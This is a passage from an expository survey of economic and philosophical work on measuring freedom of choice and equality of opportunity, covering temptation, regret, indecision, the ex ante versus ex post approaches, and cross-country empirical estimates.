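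The paper's main axiom is that adding an option never makes a menu worse if the option lies in the menu's effective opportunity set, meaning that in every state the menu already has something at least as good. Such an option gives critics no new grounds for complaint, and it may help a physician with imperfect information. Suppose a fourth treatment is worth 9 for type 1 and 5 for type 2. Adding it to the established and standard treatments leaves the critic's standard at 8 but raises the physician's average to 7, so the menu's value rises from 6 − 2K to 7 − K.

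Fear of regret can also discourage people from choosing at all. Auster and Che (2025), in *Pandora's Box Reopened*, study someone who must explore options before taking one and wants to minimize her greatest possible regret. Adding options often makes her more likely to take none, because she fears exploring the wrong ones. Recommendations can reduce this fear without removing any options.

### Options a person cannot judge

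Gekker and Piggins (2009), in *Evaluating Opportunities When People are Uncertainty Averse*, consider adding monkfish, which a diner has never eaten, to her menu of lamb, risotto and salad. If she chooses for herself, she can ignore the monkfish, so the longer menu is no worse. It is worse for her only if something else picks her dish, with probabilities she does not know.

For such cases, Gekker and Piggins derive a rule that ranks menus only by how many unknown options they contain, the fewer the better. A menu with one familiar dish therefore beats a menu with ten familiar dishes and unfamiliar monkfish, even if the first menu's only dish is horrible. They accept that their axioms describe an extreme aversion to uncertainty. This is not an objection to monotonicity for opportunity sets, because the person chooses from those sets herself.

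Indecision is a more serious problem. If Jill cannot yet decide between engineering and teaching but expects to make up her mind, she gains from having both options. In *On the aversion to incomplete preferences*, Arlegi, Bourgeois-Gironde and Hualde (2020) consider people who do not expect to make up their minds before they have to choose. They may find it unpleasant to face options they cannot compare.

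This aversion can take two forms. In the first, a person cares only about whether she can compare the options she might choose. Suppose a vegetarian's menu offers one vegetarian meal and chicken. Adding a second vegetarian meal that she cannot compare with the first makes the menu worse, but adding turkey, which she cannot compare with chicken, does not matter because she will choose neither. In the second form, any pair of options that she cannot compare makes the set worse, even if she will never choose either. This form would suit someone who has to rank a whole list of job candidates, including the weak ones.

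Arlegi and colleagues give a much graver example from William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, in which a prisoner at Auschwitz has to choose which of her two children will be killed. She would rather not have to choose, because having both options makes her responsible for the outcome, and this harms her whichever she takes. Her reason is not that she might later find out she chose wrongly. Tossing a coin would not help her, though it would remove most of the vegetarian's difficulty.

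Arlegi and colleagues suggest that such people can be identified by their preference for either option alone over having both, whereas in models of temptation and regret, having both is at least as good as having only the worse option. This is true of Gul and Pesendorfer's model, but Sarver's diner also prefers either dish alone if K is greater than 0.5, so this pattern does not distinguish indecision from strong regret.

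### Options a person cannot bring herself to take

The arguments so far concern how a fixed set of options affects the person choosing. But Côté (2020) argues in *Weakness of will and the measurement of freedom* that temptation can change how far an option is open to her.

Côté's main example is about Willy and Regina, who can each spend their evenings on job applications, logic problems, essays or drinks with friends. Both have decided to work. Regina nearly always follows through, while Willy nearly always gives in and goes out. They are equally free by any measure that depends only on which options a set contains. Côté instead gives each option a degree of access, the probability that the person would succeed in taking it if she intended to. This resembles Robeyns's robustness, except that the obstacle is within the person.

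*Nicolas Côté on measuring freedom* (2020) turns this into a rule that adds up the degrees of access. Suppose Regina's access to each of the three kinds of work is 0.95, Willy's is 0.2, and both have full access to the drinks. Regina scores 3.85 and Willy 1.6. If the pub closes for the week, Willy's access to each kind of work rises to 0.8 and Regina's stays the same. Willy's score rises to 2.4 and Regina's falls to 2.85, so under this rule the smaller set makes Willy freer and Regina less free.

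The rule also has the odd consequence that a person with no choice can count as freer than someone with several options that are hard to access. A person with one option that she is sure to be able to take scores 1, while someone with four options, each with an access of 0.2, scores 0.8.

In his thesis, *Measuring Freedom, and its Value* (2021), Côté considers the objection that temptation makes an option worse rather than less accessible. Gul and Pesendorfer's model suggests that either can be true. A diner who always eats her salad has full access to it, but having to resist the cake makes choosing it worse for her. If the cake is so tempting that she always eats it, she has hardly any access to the salad, even though it is on the menu. Willy is closer to the second case. Côté's account does not assume that the tempting option is the bad one, so a workaholic who cannot stop working has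 less access to a holiday.

Surroundings can change access too. Côté cites an experiment by Traci Mann and Andrew Ward in which dieters, after a mentally demanding task, drank twice as much milkshake in a room full of tempting food as in one with scales and diet books. The options were the same in both rooms, but leaving the milkshake was easier for these dieters in the second.

The stakes are higher when the choice is irreversible. Stanners (2017) argues that permitting physician-assisted suicide could harm patients who would request it because of a weak character, and that this harm outweighs the suffering of patients who are refused it. Even if that is right, the option harms the people who take it, so the case does not show that an untaken option harms anyone.

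### Freer but worse off

Sen separates the extent of a person's freedom from its usefulness to her. On this view, the diner may be freer but worse off with cake on the menu. Monotonicity then holds for how much freedom a set offers but not for how good the set is for the person. Gekker and Piggins likewise distinguish how much choice a menu offers from how a person evaluates it.

This is a good defence of set inclusion and counting as measures of freedom. It is a weaker defence of expected indirect utility and guaranteed dominance, which evaluate a set by how well its best option serves the person. If an option she doesn't take lowers her well-being, both criteria give the wrong value for what the set is worth to her, however free she is.

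One can also reply that people exercise freedom when they bind themselves. The diner who books a table at a salad bar chooses from a set of menus. If she can choose between {salad} and {salad, cake}, she picks the first and gets a payoff of 2. If only the longer menu is available, she gets 1. Adding the shorter menu to her choices makes her better off, so monotonicity holds for choices between menus even though it fails for choices between dishes.

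On this reply, it matters whether an option is removed for everyone or only for the person it tempts. If a canteen stops selling cake, it helps the diner who would have been tempted but deprives everyone who would have enjoyed it. If it instead opens a separate salad counter, out of sight of the cake, she can avoid the temptation by eating there, and everyone else can still buy cake. Similarly, closing the pub helps Willy but harms Regina, while having a friend keep his wallet for the week helps him without affecting her.

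However, the reply assumes that she can choose her menu calmly and in advance. An alcoholic who lives above a bar may feel the temptation whenever he could bind himself, and Sophie had no earlier chance to refuse the choice. The reply also assumes that people foresee their own behaviour. Toussaert's participants mostly did, but someone who wrongly expects to resist the cake will see no reason to book the salad bar.

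## Equality of opportunity before and after effort is known

Theories of equality of opportunity compare the opportunity sets of different people. The daughter of two doctors and the daughter of two farmhands may work equally hard at school and still end up with very different incomes. Under these theories that difference is unfair, but a difference between two doctors' daughters may be acceptable if only one of them worked hard at school.

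Economists began to formalise this idea in the 1990s. According to *Equality of opportunity* (Roemer and Trannoy, 2014), John Roemer proposed a way to calculate policies that would equalise people's opportunities to achieve a given goal, and Marc Fleurbaey, Dirk Van de gaer and others developed the theory alongside him. They divide the causes of a person's outcome into circumstances, for which nobody holds her responsible, such as her parents' education or her race, and effort, which includes everything for which she is responsible. People with the same circumstances form a type.

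Fleurbaey and Peragine (2013), in *Ex Ante Versus Ex Post Equality of Opportunity*, define a type's opportunity set as the outcomes open to its members, one for each level of effort, after any taxes and grants. Suppose members of type A get 10 for low effort and 30 for high effort, while members of type B get 14 and 20. Each person in effect chooses from her type's set by deciding how hard to work. "Ex ante" refers to the time when circumstances are fixed but effort is not, and "ex post" to the time when both are fixed. Fleurbaey and Peragine use this order for convenience, though it does not always match the real sequence of events.

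### Comparing sets or comparing people

Under the ex ante approach, which goes back to Van de gaer's 1993 doctoral thesis, opportunities are equal when every type's set has the same value. Van de gaer valued a set by the average outcome of the type's members. The best outcome would be a poor measure because an income alone does not show how much work it took. Under the ex post approach, which Roemer proposed the same year, opportunities are equal when people who make the same effort get the same outcome, whatever their type. Effort levels play the role that states played for one person, with Van de gaer averaging over them and Roemer comparing types at each one.

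The ex ante and ex post approaches can lead to different judgments of a simple transfer. In the table, the two types are the same size, and the two effort levels are equally common within each type.

| Policy | Type A (low, high effort) | Type B (low, high effort) | Gap between averages | Gap at low effort | Gap at high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No transfer | 10, 30 | 14, 20 | 3 | 4 | 10 |
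| Move 1 from A to B at low effort | 9, 30 | 15, 20 | 2 | 6 | 10 |
| Move 1 from B to A at low effort | 11, 30 | 13, 20 | 4 | 2 | 10 |
| Move 1 from A to B at high effort | 10, 29 | 14, 21 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Move 1 from A to B at both levels | 9, 29 | 15, 21 | 1 | 6 | 8 |

Moving 1 from A to B at low effort narrows the gap between their averages from 3 to 2, so it is better ex ante. But it widens the gap at low effort from 4 to 6 and leaves the gap at high effort unchanged, so it is worse ex post. Moving 1 from B to A at low effort would be worse ex ante and better ex post.

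The people who lose from the first transfer already have less than anyone else in the table. The ex ante reason for taking money from them is that their type could have had 30 by working harder, an option they did not take. On the ex post approach, that option does not affect how they compare with the members of type B who worked as little as they did.

A planner who could see how hard people work could avoid the dispute by moving money from type A to type B only among people with high effort, which both approaches favour. Governments can usually observe people's backgrounds more easily than their effort, so real policies look more like the last row. A grant to everyone of type B, paid for by everyone of type A, brings the averages closer, but it narrows the gap between types at high effort and widens it at low effort.

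If both types had the same outcome at each level of effort, their averages would also be equal, as long as high effort was equally common in both. But types with equal averages can still have different outcomes at each level. If half of each type exerts high effort, a type with outcomes of 10 at low effort and 27 at high effort has the same average, 18.5, as a type with 14 and 23, but their outcomes differ by 4 at each level. The ex ante and ex post approaches therefore disagree less about the ideal than about the steps towards it and whether equal averages are enough.

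Economists who design policies usually try to raise the lowest values rather than only equalize them, since a government could achieve equality by making everyone equally poor. Following Van de gaer, they would raise the lowest type average, and following Roemer, they would raise the average of the lowest outcomes at each level of effort. The disputed transfer raises the lowest type average from 17 to 17.5 but lowers Roemer's average from 15 to 14.5.

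### Why no ranking satisfies both

One might blame the average, which hides the fact that type A is behind at low effort. Fleurbaey and Peragine show that the conflict remains even if the ex ante approach applies only where one type is plainly better off. They consider two conditions on a ranking of policies:

- Ex post compensation: if two groups make the same effort in different circumstances, narrowing the gap between their outcomes is an improvement, provided nobody else's outcome changes.
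- Ex ante compensation: if one type has better circumstances than another, and even its smallest transfer from the government exceeds the other's largest, it is an improvement to take from some members of the first type and give to some members of the second.

They prove, using four types, that no ranking can satisfy both. For example, suppose a person's income is her grant plus her background score multiplied by her effort, which is 1 if low and 3 if high. Types A and B are as before. Types A-plus and B-plus each have a slightly better background and a slightly larger grant than A and B.

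| Type | Background | Grant | Income at low effort | Income at high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 10 | 30, rising to 30.3 |
| A-plus | 11 | 1 | 12, falling to 11.7 | 34 |
| B | 3 | 11 | 14, rising to 14.3 | 20 |
| B-plus | 4 | 12 | 16 | 24, falling to 23.7 |

The government takes 0.3 from the low-effort members of A-plus and gives it to the high-effort members of A. It also takes 0.3 from the high-effort members of B-plus and gives it to the low-effort members of B. A-plus is better placed than A in every respect, and B-plus is better placed than B, so both transfers are improvements under ex ante compensation.

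Under ex post compensation, the comparison is between people who make the same effort. At high effort, A gains and B-plus loses, so the gap between them grows from 6 to 6.6. At low effort, B gains and A-plus loses, so their gap grows from 2 to 2.6. By this standard, the same two transfers together make things worse.

In this example, ex ante compensation also has the strange effect of favouring transfers from people with 12 to people with 30, because those with 12 belong to the luckier type. But anyone who rejects ex ante compensation must accept that one type can have a better background and larger grants than another without this being a reason to move money between them.

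The proof requires only that background and money matter to different degrees at different levels of effort. In this example, a good background helps most when a person works hard, as might be true of a good school. The conflict also does not depend on an extreme dislike of inequality, since it remains if both conditions apply only to transfers in which one side gains exactly what the other loses.

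### Rewarding effort

Compensation concerns people with different circumstances. Theories of equal opportunity also need a principle of reward, which governs how outcomes may vary among people of the same type, meaning those with the same circumstances. Liberal reward requires equal transfers to everyone of the same type, so that the government does not alter differences due to effort. Under utilitarian reward, only the sum of outcomes within a type matters, however unequal they are, so it is natural to value an opportunity set by its average outcome.

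Both principles conflict with ex post compensation. To narrow the gaps between types A and B, the government might give an extra 1 to A at low effort and to B at high effort, where each is behind. But then people of the same type receive different transfers.

Fleurbaey and Peragine look for the weakest reward principle that still produces a conflict. For two groups of the same type, their minimal reward condition requires that some small sacrifice by the group receiving more from the government be worthwhile if the other group gains enough. Liberal reward and utilitarian reward each imply this condition.

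Suppose the government has paid the extra grants, so that A has 11 at low effort and 30 at high effort, while B has 14 and 21. By minimal reward, it would be better to take a little from A's low-effort members and give enough to its high-effort members, and to do the reverse in B. But A would then be further behind B at low effort, and B further behind A at high effort. Under ex post compensation that is worse, so no ranking can satisfy both principles.

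This second result depends on the strong form of ex post compensation used here, which favours narrowing a gap even if the richer group loses 5 and the poorer group gains a penny. If the principle covers only transfers in which the loss equals the gain, it no longer conflicts with minimal reward. Any ordinary measure of social welfare with a moderate aversion to inequality then satisfies both conditions. But such a measure can ignore circumstances altogether and treat a gap due to effort like a gap due to parents.

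Fleurbaey and Peragine would give priority to ex post compensation. They take equal success for equal effort to be the core of equality of opportunity, and suspect that ex ante compensation misleads people because it looks like another version of the same idea. An ex ante approach removes the conflict between compensation and reward, but it allows a society to count as fair even when two people who worked equally hard have unequal incomes.

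Later work refines both the ex post and ex ante approaches. Fleurbaey, Peragine and Ramos (2017), in *Ex Post Inequality of Opportunity Comparisons*, propose ex post criteria that account for the interaction between circumstances and effort, and find that most of them follow from conditions that look ex ante. *Opportunity-Sensitive Social Welfare* (2026) takes the ex ante approach. Its planner chooses a single number, her aversion to unequal opportunity, which determines how quickly her concern shifts towards disadvantaged types. Under fairly standard conditions, she must also value income by its logarithm, so an extra pound matters more to someone poorer.

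With logarithms, the ex ante evaluation of the disputed transfer now agrees with the ex post one. Type A's chances of 10 or 30 are as good as 17.3 for certain, and type B's chances of 14 or 20 are as good as 16.7. Moving 1 from A to B at low effort changes these figures to 16.4 and 17.3, so the gap widens and B's set becomes the more valuable one. The four-type conflict remains, however, because those transfers still bring the values of the sets closer together.

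### Two figures for the same country

Economists need a measure of effort to apply the ex post approach, but few surveys include one, and people's circumstances affect how hard they work. *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models* (2018) quotes Roemer's solution of measuring effort by a person's rank within her type. A farmhand's daughter who studies more than 80% of farmhands' daughters counts as making the same effort as a doctor's daughter who studies more than 80% of doctors' daughters, even if she studies fewer hours. In practice, economists usually rank people by income within their type.

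*Inherited inequality and the distribution of opportunities* (Brunori, Ferreira and Salas-Rojo, 2026) applies both approaches to the same household surveys. The circumstances it uses are sex, ethnicity or caste, place of birth, and parents' education and occupation, though India's survey lacks parents' occupations and South Africa's lacks place of birth. An algorithm sorts people into types by finding the divisions that best predict income.

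The ex ante and ex post figures are both the Gini coefficient of adjusted incomes, expressed as a share of the Gini coefficient of actual incomes. The Gini coefficient is an index of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same income. The ex ante adjustment replaces each person's income with an estimate of her type's average. The ex post adjustment uses an estimate of the full distribution of incomes in each type to divide each income by the average, across types, at the same rank. This removes differences between ranks and keeps those between types.

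| Country and year | Gini coefficient of income | Share due to circumstances, ex ante | Share due to circumstances, ex post |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, 2018 | 0.497 | 44.1% | 58.8% |
| India, 2012 | 0.527 | 52.9% | 62.0% |
| South Africa, 2017 | 0.610 | 76.7% | 81.1% |
| United States, 2018 | 0.389 | 39.6% | 36.3% |

The ex post share is usually higher because two types can have the same average income but different incomes at most ranks. In China, the ex ante algorithm produced a type whose average income was close to the national average. The ex post algorithm, which compares whole distributions, divided the same people among four types, one with an average income 52% above the national average and another about 30% below it.

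The American exception depends on the inequality index. With the mean logarithmic deviation, another common index, the American shares are 12.3% ex ante and 17.3% ex post, and the ex post share is higher than the ex ante share in all four countries.

The statistical method matters too, as a larger comparison shows. *Global Estimates of Opportunity and Mobility* (Ferreira, Peragine and colleagues, 2026) describes a database covering 72 countries and 196 surveys. The database gives two ex ante estimates, one from a single tree (one sequence of divisions into types) and a more reliable one from a forest, which averages 200 trees. The ex post estimate comes from a single tree because the researchers knew of no suitable forest method.

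| Country and year | Ex ante, one tree | Ex ante, forest | Ex post, one tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colombia, 2010 | 45.8% | 48.0% | 62.2% |
| Romania, 2019 | 44.2% | 42.2% | 58.1% |
| Netherlands, 2019 | 24.8% | 33.6% | 41.6% |
| Germany, 2019 | 28.8% | 31.3% | 26.5% |
| Uzbekistan, 2016 | 20.8% | 39.5% | 19.9% |

In Uzbekistan, the forest figure is twice the ex post figure, but the figures from the two single trees are nearly equal, so most of the gap probably comes from the method rather than from the definition of equal opportunity. In Colombia and Romania, both ex ante figures are well below the ex post one, which suggests a real difference in the spread of incomes within types.

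Across the whole database, ex ante and ex post measures correlate strongly. But Ramos and Van de gaer (2020), in *Is Inequality of Opportunity Robust to the Measurement Approach?*, found that the choice between them greatly changed country rankings. They applied twelve measures to European surveys from 2005 and 2011. In 2005, the ranking based on type averages had a correlation of at least 0.87 with the rankings from two other ex ante measures, but only 0.41 with the ranking from a standard ex post measure.

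Two differences probably explain much of the disagreement. Ramos and Van de gaer measured effort directly, using people's own education, occupation, work status and marital status, instead of by rank. They also compared only European countries, many of which have similar levels of inequality, whereas the database ranges from Denmark to South Africa. Either approach will show that opportunities are less equal in South Africa than in Denmark. But Germany and the Netherlands are about 2 points apart on the forest figures and 15 points apart ex post.

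Brunori and colleagues also estimate the quantity that Roemer wanted governments to raise, the average of the lowest incomes at each rank. To keep tiny groups from driving the result, they use the worst-off types that together make up at least a tenth of the population. This floor is about 60% of average income in both China and the United States, although circumstances account for a much larger share of inequality in China. It is about 40% in India and 35% in South Africa. But Roemer's objective is the floor's absolute level, which was about $30,000 in the United States in 2018 and much lower in the other three countries.

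### Luck and the coin toss

Measuring effort by rank counts everything the survey misses as effort, which is a serious weakness. If a survey does not record childhood illness, people whom illness held back will appear to have worked less than others of their type. The same is true of bad luck. Fleurbaey and Peragine avoid the difficulty in theory by treating luck as a circumstance, but researchers cannot use a survey to sort people by how lucky they have been.

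Luck also raises a conflict between equal chances and equal outcomes. In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond considered two people with an equal claim to something that only one of them can have. A planner could give it to the first person or toss a coin. Someone who looks only at the final distribution will see no difference, because one person goes without either way, but Diamond thought the coin toss fairer because it gives both a chance. *What is the general Welfare?* (2025) describes policies of this kind as treating equals equally ex ante but not ex post, and notes that society accepts them in randomised experiments. It also warns against confusing this distinction with Fleurbaey and Peragine's, in which "ex post" refers to the effort people have made rather than the resolution of uncertainty. Unlike the low-effort members of type A, the loser of the toss could not have chosen a better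 option. The planner also can offer no more than an equal chance, whereas a government that could observe effort could in principle give equal incomes to people who worked equally hard.
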